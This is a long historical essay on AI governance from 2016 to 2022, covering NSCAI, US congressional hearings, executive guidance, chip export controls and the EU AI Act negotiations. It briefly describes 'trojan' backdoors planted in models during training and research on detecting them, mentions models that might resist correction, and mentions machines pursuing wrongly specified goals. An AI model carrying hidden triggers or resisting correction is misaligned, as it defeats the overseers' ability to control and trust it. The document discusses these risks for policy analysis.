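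US intelligence agencies adopted six AI principles in July 2020, promising to follow the law, be transparent and accountable, counter bias, keep human judgment in decisions that affect people's rights, make systems secure and resilient, and draw on outside science. A companion framework gave analysts questions to answer, such as who would test a system and how often somebody would review it. This suited agencies whose software mostly sorts information, because periodic review helps catch gradual problems that might otherwise go unnoticed, such as a translation program slowly getting worse.

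In June 2022 the Pentagon published the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan for putting its five principles into practice. It assigned tasks to particular offices in six areas, including acquisition, the workforce and the trust of the troops who would use the systems. On the scale of mention, assessment, commitment and action, this was the start of action, though on reliability rather than advanced AI risk. The Department of Defense's 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 then required weapons that use AI to be consistent with the principles and the plan.

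### Who did the testing

There is less evidence of what staff did than there is official paperwork. In June 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general found that some units and contractors did not consistently protect the data in their AI projects. The inspector general also told the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was meant to spread AI through the armed forces, to adopt a standard definition of AI and keep a central record of projects. An early inventory, which the Government Accountability Office reviewed in 2022, listed at least 685 AI projects.

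The Pentagon had a chief of AI testing, Jane Pinelis. It was also the only national security body with a dedicated lead for responsible AI, according to NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of its 2021 final report. At other agencies, employees typically did this work part-time and as volunteers.

The commission also found existing test methods insufficient for AI. Trained systems often fail suddenly at the limits of what they can do, and those limits are hard to predict. Agencies had no common measure of whether a system would perform as intended, and the commission concluded that they needed "an entirely new type" of testing.

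This is difficult to reconcile with the commission's chapter on weapons, where it judged existing Pentagon procedures "capable of ensuring" that the country would field safe and reliable autonomous weapons. A review board's decisions can only be as reliable as the test results it sees. Perhaps the commissioners meant that the procedures would be adequate once the new tests existed, since the weapons chapter refers readers to the testing chapter for improvements. In any case, progress was slow, and the National Academies were still advising the Air Force to appoint a senior official for AI testing in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023).

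### The commission and its money

Congress set up the commission in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Its mandate, quoted in NSCAI's *The Final Report*, was to recommend ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defence. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the 15 commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Schmidt was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was the vice-chair.

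Some of the other commissioners knew the argument about advanced AI risk well. Jason Matheny had co-led the task force that asked for research on self-modifying AI in 2016. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had commissioned the 2009 meeting of researchers that was sceptical of an intelligence explosion. The commission also included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Andrew Moore, who had left Carnegie Mellon for Google. Their companies sold computing services to the government and could expect to gain from higher spending on AI. A commission with those members and instructions to advance AI was unlikely to recommend slowing down, though this does not show that their advice was wrong.

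In its interim report of November 2019, the commission called leadership in AI a national security priority and left its full recommendations for later. Three groups concerned with catastrophic risk then sent the commission a comment, published by the Future of Life Institute (2020). They praised its papers on the COVID-19 pandemic and asked it to include pandemics and other non-traditional dangers in its main work. The final report came out in March 2021 and had 16 chapters and about 750 pages, including draft laws and executive orders that Congress and the president could use directly.

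The commission wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025, with the necessary data, software and training in place. It proposed a new White House body for technology competition and more routes into government for technical staff. In chips, it wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries. (The government took a harder step in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China.)

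Andrea Peterson, writing for the science policy service FYI, reported that the commission wanted to double civilian AI research spending every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Working backwards, that means $2 billion in 2022 and $62 billion over the five years. The 2022 figure is nearly twice what the government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. Part of the new money would go through a National Technology Foundation, alongside existing research agencies. The commission called $40 billion a "modest down payment".

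### AGI in the final report

Congress had defined AI broadly enough to include AGI. One of the five definitions in the commission's founding act covers any "artificial system designed to think or act like a human". NSCAI's chapter explaining the technology, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, lists "more general artificial intelligence" as one of five research frontiers, alongside topics such as edge computing (running AI on small devices instead of in data centres). The commission noted that AI's skills so far were narrow and deep, and fundamentally different from people's.

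In the same chapter, the NSCAI admitted that forecasting AI was difficult. It wrote that five years earlier, few would have predicted systems that write text "almost indistinguishable from human prose". It used this as evidence that AI was ready to deploy, whereas the White House committee of 2016 had wanted officials to watch for such surprises.

### Accidents, and a case against a treaty

The commission did take one route to catastrophe seriously, an accidental war. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* warns that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could cause "unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability". A weapon might fail, two countries' weapons might interact in ways neither had tested, or machines and people might misread a signal. AI would also speed up fighting, leaving less time to de-escalate.

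The machines in this account can be simple programs with no goals of their own. Two such programs can start a battle if one navy's boats automatically fire when approached and another's automatically approach when fired upon. The commission suggested an agreement with Russia and China on how autonomous systems should behave when they meet, modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It also suggested "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop a conflict from escalating unless a human decided to escalate it.

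The National Security Commission on AI opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It objected that states had no agreed definition of them, though this is partly a result of disagreement over the ban itself. The difficulty of verification is a stronger objection, because a crewed and an uncrewed version of a weapon may differ only in their software, and no state would let foreign inspectors read the code. The commission also expected Russia and China to break their promises, so that a ban would mainly restrain law-abiding countries, and it feared a split among allies if some joined and the United States did not. It left room for later limits on specific technologies if they could be verified, and asked for research on verification methods, such as tamper-proof records that inspectors could spot-check.

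### Who may launch a nuclear weapon

The commission wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same, although nobody could verify such promises. According to public reports, Russia had previously installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorisation. Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that their country would make such a promise.

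The commission called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma". If it were one, the promise would be useless, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The reasoning the commission actually gave, that countries have less incentive to automate if they trust others not to, describes a different game. Here are some illustrative values for one country, where higher is better:

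| | Rival keeps humans in charge | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in charge | 3 | 0 |
| Automate | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the rival keeps humans in charge, doing the same is worth 3p, and automating is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Keeping humans in charge is better when p is above one half. A promise can therefore help without inspections if it raises each side's estimate of p above one half. If automating alone were worth 4 instead of 2, automating would be better for every value of p, and no promise would change that.

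This also explains how the commission could support an unverifiable promise on nuclear launch while rejecting an unverifiable ban on autonomous weapons. Few leaders would want a machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake, whereas an army that secretly kept autonomous weapons might gain an advantage. The commission noted one exception, a leader who trusts machines more than subordinates to carry out a launch order.

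The promise also has a gap, because the commission accepted AI in early warning, where it could combine data from several sensors and perhaps eliminate false alarms. A president with a few minutes to decide would depend on what the software reported, and a human would formally authorise a launch that the software had in effect recommended.

The Pentagon adopted the idea in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. This includes actions that inform those decisions, which partly closes the gap.

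### Whether talk of a race is dangerous

The commission justified its spending mainly by pointing to China. In a January 2021 draft, it wrote that China had set goals in 2017, with timelines and resources, for leading the world in AI by 2030, and warned that China could overtake the United States as the leading AI power within a decade. It separately accused China of a "centrally-directed systematic plan" to extract AI knowledge from abroad through espionage, recruitment and investment. Researchers who had studied the 2017 development plan closely saw it as a looser list of wishes from which companies and local governments chose. On that reading, the 2017 goals are a poor guide to how much Beijing controlled, though China could still be a strong competitor.

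The commissioners were more careful about the present. Work told reporters that China was not ahead overall. He divided AI into six layers, from talent and data to the integration of finished systems, and put China ahead in three (Breaking Defense, 2021).

In "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned against describing AI development as a race. They thought this language could do harm even if nobody was racing, by spreading fear and making it harder for countries to work together on safety. If a race did begin, developers would have reason to cut corners, the rivalry might turn into open conflict, and a winner might hold too much power. They proposed presenting AI as a shared project with benefits for everyone.

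Talk of winning an AI race could make officials more willing to skip tests. Suppose that skipping six months of tests raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points and its chance of a serious accident by 5. If being first has value V and an accident would do harm L, skipping the tests looks worthwhile when 0.20V is greater than 0.05L, or when V is more than a quarter of L. Officials who hear that the winner will dominate the century will put V higher, although an accident would be just as harmful. They may also leave out the part of L that falls on other countries.

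The commission accepted much of this account, writing that competition could push states to field "new and untested systems" and to favour faster designs that leave people less time to intervene. But it expected Russia and China to behave this way whatever Americans said, and thought falling behind them was the greater danger. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that the country should "embrace the AI competition". The draft's reasons were that China was using AI to repress its Uyghur minority, that companies that dominated the world's digital platforms could extend parts of that system of control abroad, and that a country that had lost the lead would have little influence over safety standards.

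That argument is strong where a rival would cut corners anyway, since American silence would not have made Russian weapons safer. It is weaker where the rival is reacting to the United States. China wrote its 2017 plan after watching an American-owned program win at Go, and its officials feared an arms race. The commission wanted a regular security dialogue with China, and its January draft opposed cutting technology ties that benefited basic research and American companies. But it also proposed an international pressure campaign against Russia and China if they refused to make the nuclear promise, which was unlikely to make such a dialogue easier.

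Nobody has measured whether the commission's language caused anyone to skip a test, so the dispute depends on judgments about how rivals respond. The language later spread to AGI, which is more dangerous. In November 2024 another congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported. The NSCAI had wanted to win a competition in systems that engineers could test, withdraw and repair, but a country that cut corners to build AGI first might not be able to correct its mistake.

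## The US Congress and civilian agencies, 2016–2022

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in August 2018, less than two years after its first hearing on AI. By then OpenAI, a laboratory trying to build AGI, had twice told members that the government should measure the field's progress. One bill had also defined AGI, but the main AI laws that followed left the definition out. Civilian agencies under Presidents Trump and Biden mostly wrote guidance for systems that companies already sold. The chip export controls of October 2022, the most forceful measure of the period, had a military purpose.

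### The Senate hearing of November 2016

On 30 November 2016, three weeks after Trump's election, the Senate Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, published by Senator Ted Cruz's office, describes it as the first to focus solely on AI. The 2003 House hearing had discussed superhuman machines, but in connection with nanotechnology. In his opening statement, Cruz, a Texas Republican, mostly talked about competition. He called the United States the preeminent leader in AI, but warned that this could soon change and that ceding the lead to China or Russia could have implications for national security.

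The four witnesses were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer.

Senators also raised road safety and jobs. Gary Peters, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, hoped AI could prevent some of the country's 35,000 road deaths a year, 94 percent of which involved human error, according to Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016). Bill Nelson of Florida asked, "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?", as Inverse reported. To meet foreign competition, Moore proposed preparing a million high school students for the AI industry (Spice, *U.S. Needs To Train More AI Experts To Stave Off Global Competitors*, 2016).

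Cruz also brought up Skynet, the hostile computer network in the "Terminator" films, and Elon Musk's remark that building AI was like "summoning the demon". Musk was co-chairman of OpenAI at the time, and one of his colleagues was on the panel. The panel saw no imminent threat, according to CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016).

The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) recorded some of the replies. Horvitz thought there was a lot of hype about general AI. Moore compared current systems to "idiot savants" that could only search the space people prescribed for them. Brockman said general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", and that it was more important to work on questions people could answer now. Horvitz thought it was unsettled, for example, who was liable when an intelligent computer made a mistake.

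Brockman's range, which begins in November 2026, was too wide to guide policy. If the probability is spread evenly over the 90 years, AGI has about an 11 percent chance of arriving by 2036. If it is spread evenly over doublings, so that AGI is as likely to take 10 to 20 years as 20 to 40, the chance is 30 percent. Nobody asked Brockman which distribution he meant. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, recalled the estimate in later Senate testimony as a sign of how far the field had come.

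### Contests, monitoring and "telemetry"

Brockman was more specific in writing, asking Congress in *Statement of Greg Brockman* for more basic research, public measurement of progress, and closer coordination between industry and government on safety.

He argued for measurement because advanced AI had "seemed just around the corner for decades", so the public needed data to tell progress from hype. Contests could supply that data. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set a 150-mile desert course for driverless cars, and the best entrant covered seven miles. In 2007, six of eleven teams completed a harder urban course. Anyone could see how much the cars had improved, and researchers had a clear goal.

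Testing general systems would be harder. A fixed set of photographs is enough to test a program that labels images, because the program's answers do not change the photographs. A system that acts in the world changes its situation with each action, so the test must respond to what it does. Brockman also wanted the government to monitor the field as a whole and forecast its progress. He supported the White House committee's plan to watch for milestones, and suggested that laboratories meet officials regularly to provide "the telemetry needed to calibrate policy responses".

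On safety, he pointed to the internet, which engineers had built with security as an afterthought and were still repairing. He cited the "Concrete Problems" paper, which OpenAI had helped write. But, like the White House committee, he proposed no duty to report. He also shared Cruz's main concern, writing that the United States must lead in developing AI and that "the best way to ensure a good future is to invent it".

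### The House hearing of June 2018

Two more subcommittees held AI hearings over the following fifteen months. *Digital Decision-Making* (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, 2019) records the communications subcommittee's hearing, and *Game Changers* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2018) records the House information technology subcommittee's. AGI was on the official agenda when two House science subcommittees met on 26 June 2018. The *Hearing Charter* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2018) lists understanding the difference between narrow and general intelligence as one purpose of the meeting.

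The transcript *Artificial Intelligence—With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018) begins with a statement by Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican, who said AGI was decades away. She asked whether people might one day lose control of machines they had created, and said this sounded far-fetched but scientists were discussing it. She added that her constituents cared more about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs. She then spoke of AGI's potential to help with today's problems, apparently meaning AI in general.

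Tim Persons was chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. He presented its recent study of AI, based on the views of a group of experts. He said general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all". He asked for better data on jobs, research on explaining AI decisions, and regulatory sandboxes where companies could test products under supervision.

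Brockman disagreed on timing. He defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and named three ways it could cause dangerous, rapid change:

- Machines might pursue goals that their operators had specified wrongly.
- Malicious people might take over systems already in use.
- The economy might grow out of control, for its own sake and not to improve people's lives.

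The first is the risk of a mistaken objective, which nobody had raised at the 2003 House hearing. Congress had now heard about it from someone whose company was trying to build advanced AI.

### Brockman's argument from computing power

Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, asked why Brockman and the GAO disagreed. Brockman replied that OpenAI had found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Moore's law (the long-running trend of chip performance doubling roughly every 18 months) would have given only a 12-fold increase over the same period.

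He expected the trend to last another five years on proven hardware. That would allow about 17 more doublings, a further increase of roughly 145,000 times. He compared this to a phone battery that lasts a day, then 800 years, then 100 million years. He said nobody could confidently rule out that this would produce AGI, though he did not claim that it would.

The forecast was too high, and money was an obvious obstacle. If a large training run cost $1 million in 2018 and the price of computation fell by three quarters over the next five years, a run 145,000 times as large would have cost about $36 billion in 2023. No developer spent close to that on a single run. But the computation used in training did keep growing fast, and Brockman's conclusion did not depend on the full forecast rate, because he was arguing against ruling AGI out, which takes much less evidence than predicting it.

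Persons replied that handling such complex problems was "much easier to say than to do", and that human intelligence was hard to mimic when nobody could define it. The first point was fair, but the second mattered less for neural networks, which do not need written rules. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, thought the expert opinions in the GAO's study were already a little dated, since the experts had met about a year earlier. Foster had used neural networks to classify particle collisions in the 1990s. He told the hearing that the algorithms had changed little since then, but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking".

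Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had led the creation of the ImageNet dataset, said her doomsday scenario was to wake up in twenty years and find that the people building and leading the technology were still not diverse. Her examples were face recognition that works best on white men and software that makes unfair loan decisions. Members of Congress could picture both problems more easily than AGI, and could legislate on them without first agreeing on a forecast.

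### What members asked for, and what followed

Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, asked the three witnesses to answer yes or no on whether losing dominance in AI would put the country "in a really bad spot", and all three said yes. Nobody asked them for a yes or no on whether a laboratory should have to show that it could control a system before building it.

When Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked about a new agency for AI, Brockman said that existing ones were enough. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and others could set up standard tests and competitions. He also told Weber he did not think "we have much ability to change the timeline". That view was convenient for a company trying to build AGI, and Congress, which paid for much of the basic research and could restrict chip sales, had some reason to doubt it.

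Brockman had changed his position on one point since 2016, when he told the senators that the biggest risk was losing the field's openness. This time, when Debbie Lesko, an Arizona Republican, asked about espionage, he replied that laboratories were starting to discuss which results were "too powerful" to share, and that the decision was up to each company. Government officials who learn about AI from published papers know less when companies stop publishing.

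Foster wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given Congress expert advice until Congress stopped funding it in the 1990s. He asked whether anyone on the panel thought Congress had enough technical capacity for issues like AI. Congress did not revive the office, but in January 2019 the GAO set up a larger science and technology team, with Persons as one of its leaders. Congress also quickly passed a bill on quantum computing, which the science committee's chairman had promoted at the hearing as a response to China. President Trump signed it in December 2018.

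### A definition of AGI that Congress dropped

LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) records that senators introduced the bill on 12 December 2017, the day of the "Digital Decision-Making" hearing. Its main sponsor was Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State. The bill would have created an AI advisory committee at the Commerce Department, but it died in the Commerce Committee.

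The bill defined AI, narrow AI and AGI separately. It defined AGI as a notional future system at least as advanced as a person in cognitive, emotional and social behaviour. Under this demanding definition, a system that could do all the work of a research laboratory but lacked a person's emotional and social abilities would not qualify, although it could be very dangerous and would have met Brockman's definition, which was based on economic work.

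| Text | How it defines AI | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| FUTURE of AI bill, 2017 | Five overlapping descriptions, from systems that learn to systems that think like people | Has its own definition |
| Defence act for fiscal year 2019 | Much the same five descriptions | No separate definition |
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives | No separate definition |

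The defence act kept the broad definition of AI, which covered AGI without naming it. The AI provisions in the following year's defence bills dealt with other subjects. According to *The Game Is Afoot* (2019), a survey by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the House version would have helped the Pentagon build a skilled workforce and address ethical issues, and the Senate version would have applied AI to cybersecurity.

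The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the defence act for fiscal year 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto, which was unrelated to AI. Congress set up a White House AI office and an advisory committee, told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and ordered a task force to plan a shared research resource. The act's new definition of AI was close to the OECD's. It suited a research programme well and no longer required Congress to decide whether machines think. But the definition did not depend on how capable a system was, so the law gave officials no threshold for treating an extremely capable system differently from a simple one, such as a spam filter.

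Losing the term AGI probably made little practical difference by itself, since Cantwell's bill would only have created an advisory committee. But a defined term makes it easier for later lawmakers to impose a related duty, such as an annual report on how close AGI might be.

### Trump's orders and the limits of the 2020 guidance

On 11 February 2019 Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. The order, which provided no new money, directed agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets, open more federal data and computing power to researchers, train workers, and protect the American advantage from rivals. It also called for a plan from NIST on technical standards and guidance from the White House budget office on regulation.

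The budget office published a draft of the guidance in January 2020 and the final memorandum that November. Before regulating AI in the private sector, agencies had to weigh ten principles, including public trust, fairness, transparency and safety. They also had to avoid needlessly hampering innovation or adopting precautionary rules so strict that society would lose the benefits of AI. An agency could decide against a new rule if existing law was enough, or try a pilot programme first.

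This was sensible for many products. If a medical program misses 3 percent of tumours and doctors miss 5 percent, more patients will die if a regulator insists on perfection. But the comparison requires a record of errors, and no such record would exist for the first system that might escape human control.

The budget office's memorandum covered only narrow AI and excluded general AI, including systems able to improve their own abilities beyond the human level. A transport or drug regulator had little use for rules on AGI in 2020, so the exclusion was reasonable for each agency separately. But the budget office did not name anyone else to deal with the excluded systems. Nor did it ask regulators to test new rules against more powerful systems, as Owen Cotton-Barratt had advised British MPs to do.

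In June 2019, White House science officials in the same administration reissued the 2016 research plan, updating each strategy but keeping the passage on long-term safety and value alignment. The new material on safety focused on nearer-term problems, above all attacks on trained models. It cited work at the intelligence agencies' research arm on "trojans", hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and later triggers with a chosen signal.

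Some of that work could also help with advanced AI, because a method for finding behaviour that an attacker has hidden in a network might also find behaviour that arose by accident in training. Still, the update set no budget or deadline for the long-term problems, so the passage remained as weak a commitment as it had been three years earlier.

### Biden's first two years

The task force on a research resource began work in June 2021. Its members included Fei-Fei Li, and one of its leaders was Lynne Parker, who had co-led the team behind the 2016 research plan. Brockman had told the House in 2018 that OpenAI's recent success at a complex video game had taken around 10,000 machines, and that he did not see how a university could get access to so many. The task force proposed a national pool of computing power and data for academics, and in its final report of January 2023 put the cost at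 $2.6 billion over six years.

Such a pool would let independent researchers examine large models for dangerous behaviour, which only a few companies could otherwise do. It would also let more people build large models. Which effect is larger depends on who gets the computing time and what they use it for.

On 4 October 2022 the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five principles:

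1. People should have safe and effective systems, tested before use and monitored afterwards.
2. Algorithms should not discriminate against them.
3. They should have control over how others use their data.
4. They should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached a decision that affects them.
5. They should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a person who can fix problems.

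The Blueprint was not binding and applied to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. A simple program that screens tenants would therefore count, but a far more capable model that a laboratory was still testing would not. China's registry similarly covered influence over the public, not capability. The Blueprint's first principle did allow that testing might show a system should not go into use at all. The rest of the document dealt with cases in which people wronged by a system could still complain to someone.

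NIST published two drafts of its AI risk framework, in March and August 2022. The second divided risk management into four functions. An organisation assigns responsibilities (govern), works out where and how it will use a system (map), tests the system (measure), and decides what to do about the risks (manage). A hospital buying a program that reads scans might make a senior doctor responsible for it, identify which patients it will be used for, compare its errors across patient groups, and avoid using it for children if it does badly on their scans.

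The steps in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework could apply to a very capable system, since they do not depend on the kind of harm. NIST's first draft counted damage to whole systems, such as finance or global supply chains, as well as to people and organisations. Measurement would be the difficult step, because nobody had a reliable test of whether a model would resist correction. The framework was voluntary, and a company could follow all of it and still decide for itself that the remaining risk was acceptable. In the final version of January 2023, NIST did advise safely stopping development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present.

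### The chip export controls of 7 October 2022

Three days after the Blueprint came out, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips, the tools for making them, and computers that contain them. These rules were binding and applied to computing power, the input Brockman had told Congress to watch.

A chip needed a licence if it reached both a processing threshold and a communication threshold. The processing score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, and the threshold was 4,800. The communication threshold was 600 gigabytes per second in and out of the chip. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, reached both and so needed a licence. It could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connections ran at 600 gigabytes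 per second.

The second threshold, on communication speed, made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a fast chip with slow connections spends much of its time waiting. But a chip was exempt if it fell below either threshold. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power as the A100 but slower connections, at 400 gigabytes per second. The department removed the communication threshold a year later.

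Separate rules covered supercomputers, which the department defined as machines able to perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. Other rules restricted equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories without a licence.

The department cited national security and foreign policy. It said that China used advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to carry out surveillance that violated human rights. It did not mention loss of control over AI. The national security commission had asked only for a two-generation lead, but in a speech that September, Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country needed as large a lead as possible.

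The export controls show that by 2022 officials thought a government could change the timeline of AI, at least in another country. Controlling chips was a practical way to do this because the most advanced ones came from a few companies and regulators could define them by measurable limits. Within the United States, no federal rule limited how many A100 chips a laboratory could buy or required it to disclose what it was training on them.

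## Drafting the EU AI Act, 2020–2022

While the United States was restricting chip exports, the European Union was negotiating a law that would require developers to test and document some AI systems before selling them. The drafters classified systems by intended use, which worked for software built for one task, such as reading medical scans or ranking job applicants, but not for a model that can do both. Between November 2021 and November 2022, the member states' negotiators tried three ways of handling such models.

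### From the White Paper to the proposal

The European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence: A European approach to excellence and trust* on 19 February 2020. The paper had two aims, to get more people to use AI and to protect them from its dangers. It opens by listing those dangers as opaque decisions, discrimination, intrusion into private life and criminal use (reproduced in the AI Standards Hub's *White paper on artificial intelligence*). The Commission suggested binding duties only for high-risk applications, and thought that recruitment software should always count as high-risk.

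On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, modelled on the EU's product-safety laws. A toy maker, for instance, checks a toy against legal safety requirements, declares that it complies and attaches the CE mark, after which shops anywhere in the EU can sell it. The Commission wanted to treat AI systems in much the same way. The company that puts a system on the market under its own name, called the provider, states what the system is for, and that intended purpose places it in one of four tiers:

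- Prohibited practices, such as social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live face recognition by the police in public places.
- High-risk systems, which are either safety parts of products that already need outside certification or have a use on a list covering eight areas, including employment and critical infrastructure.
- Systems with transparency duties. A chatbot's provider has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has to label it.
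- Everything else, such as spam filters, with no new duties.

### What a CV-screening tool would have to do

Suppose a firm in Lyon sells a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The Commission's high-risk list includes systems for "screening or filtering applications", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, a legal publisher's blog post. The firm's main duties appear in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), which mostly kept the Commission's wording on them:

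1. Work out how the program could harm applicants, for instance by ranking women lower because most past recruits were men, and reduce those risks.
2. Train it on relevant and representative data. The firm may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias.
3. Document how it built, trained and tested the program, and keep records.
4. Give employers clear instructions, including the program's limits.
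5. Design it so that a competent recruiter can oversee it.
6. Make it accurate, robust and secure against attack.
7. Check that it meets all these requirements, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and enter the program in a public EU database.
8. Monitor it after sale and report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

The first six duties would turn most of the EU expert group's seven requirements into law. National authorities could inspect the firm's training data and, where necessary, its source code. They could also order the firm to correct the program or withdraw it from the market.

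The main weakness is the seventh step, in which the firm assesses itself. The Commission reserved outside assessment for remote biometric identification and for products that already needed it, reasoning that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the other risks. Wolters Kluwer's contributor thought the proposal was "far from being sufficient" to protect workers. Still, the method fits this kind of software reasonably well, because the firm knows what the program is for and an authority can withdraw the program if it goes wrong.

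### A model with no single purpose

Customers of a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 could use it to summarise CVs, draft advertisements or answer medical questions. GPT-3 clearly met the Commission's definition of AI, which the European Parliament's summary of the proposal describes as "future-proof". However, if a developer sold access to such a model without naming a purpose, there was no basis for placing it in a risk tier.

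Suppose the Lyon firm builds its program on a model of this kind. As the provider, the firm has to show that the training data were suitable, but the model's developer has the data and may regard them as a trade secret. If tests show that the program marks down applicants with foreign names, the firm can add a filter but may be unable to retrain the model. Other companies using the same model may have the same problem, and each would have to discover it separately.

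Shifting all the duties to the developer causes the opposite problem. The developer can fix the model but does not know whether customers will use it for hiring, marking exams or suggesting recipes, and cannot assess the risks of every possible use in advance.

The European Commission did not include a separate category for general-purpose AI models in its 2021 proposal. It only asked, in a recital, that suppliers of components such as pre-trained models cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that build products on them.

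### Three answers from the Council

National governments negotiate their version of an EU law in the Council of the EU, where a different country chairs the talks every six months. The Council's drafts call these models "general purpose AI systems", meaning systems whose functions, such as translation or question answering, apply in many contexts.

| Text | The developer's duties | When they start | Opt-out |
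|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None specific to general-purpose systems | – | – |
| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | None, unless the developer itself gives the system a regulated purpose | – | – |
| French presidency, May 2022 | Some of the high-risk requirements, if the system may have high-risk uses | When the law applies | Exclude high-risk uses in the instructions |
| Czech presidency, adopted December 2022 | All the high-risk requirements, as adapted by the Commission, under the same condition | When the Commission's detailed rules apply | Exclude all high-risk uses in the instructions |

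The Slovenian presidency followed the product-safety logic and concluded that selling a general-purpose system should not trigger any duties, because such a system had no intended purpose. Anyone who gave the system a regulated purpose or built it into a regulated product would become the provider. *Eyes of a peacock's feather*, a commentary on the draft, grouped this treatment of general-purpose systems with the new exemptions for national security and research.

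The French presidency deleted the exemption six months later. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) applied the requirements on risk management, data, documentation, instructions, accuracy and security directly to developers. Developers also had to give companies building high-risk products the information they needed to comply, but did not have to reveal trade secrets. The French left out the articles on record-keeping and human oversight, perhaps because these depend heavily on where a system is used.

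They also exempted small and medium-sized companies, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than 250 employees and finances below certain limits. A company's headcount is a poor guide to what its models can do, since a small laboratory can rent a lot of computing power.

A developer could opt out of the duties by stating in its instructions that nobody should use the model for high-risk purposes such as hiring. The statement had to be in good faith and did not count if the developer had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A literal reading of this condition would rule out the opt-out for almost any popular model, while a generous reading would require only one sentence in the manual.

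The French presidency required developers who had opted out to act once they learned of "statistically significant trends" of misuse. The Czech presidency dropped the statistical test and required them to respond in proportion to the scale of the misuse and the seriousness of the risk. This better covered rare but grave cases, such as a single customer using a model to plan an attack, which would not have counted as a trend under the French text.

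In the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), the Czechs extended the requirements to the whole high-risk chapter, including human oversight, but none of them would apply until the Commission adopted an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that national officials vote on. According to the Council's cover note, the member states would "keep the final say". The Commission was to consult, assess the impact and adopt the act within 18 months of the law's entry into force, and if it missed that deadline, the developers' duties would not begin.

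The French and Czech versions both required developers to monitor their general-purpose systems after sale, but neither included the article on reporting serious incidents among the developers' duties.

### Who pressed for what

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks such as human extinction, was the most persistent advocate of covering general-purpose systems. It published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) in August, before the Slovenian draft. According to a *Literature note on Future of Life*, the institute asked the EU to account for the "full (and future) risks of AI", but its example was GPT-3's tendency to associate Muslims with violence, a harm that officials already recognised.

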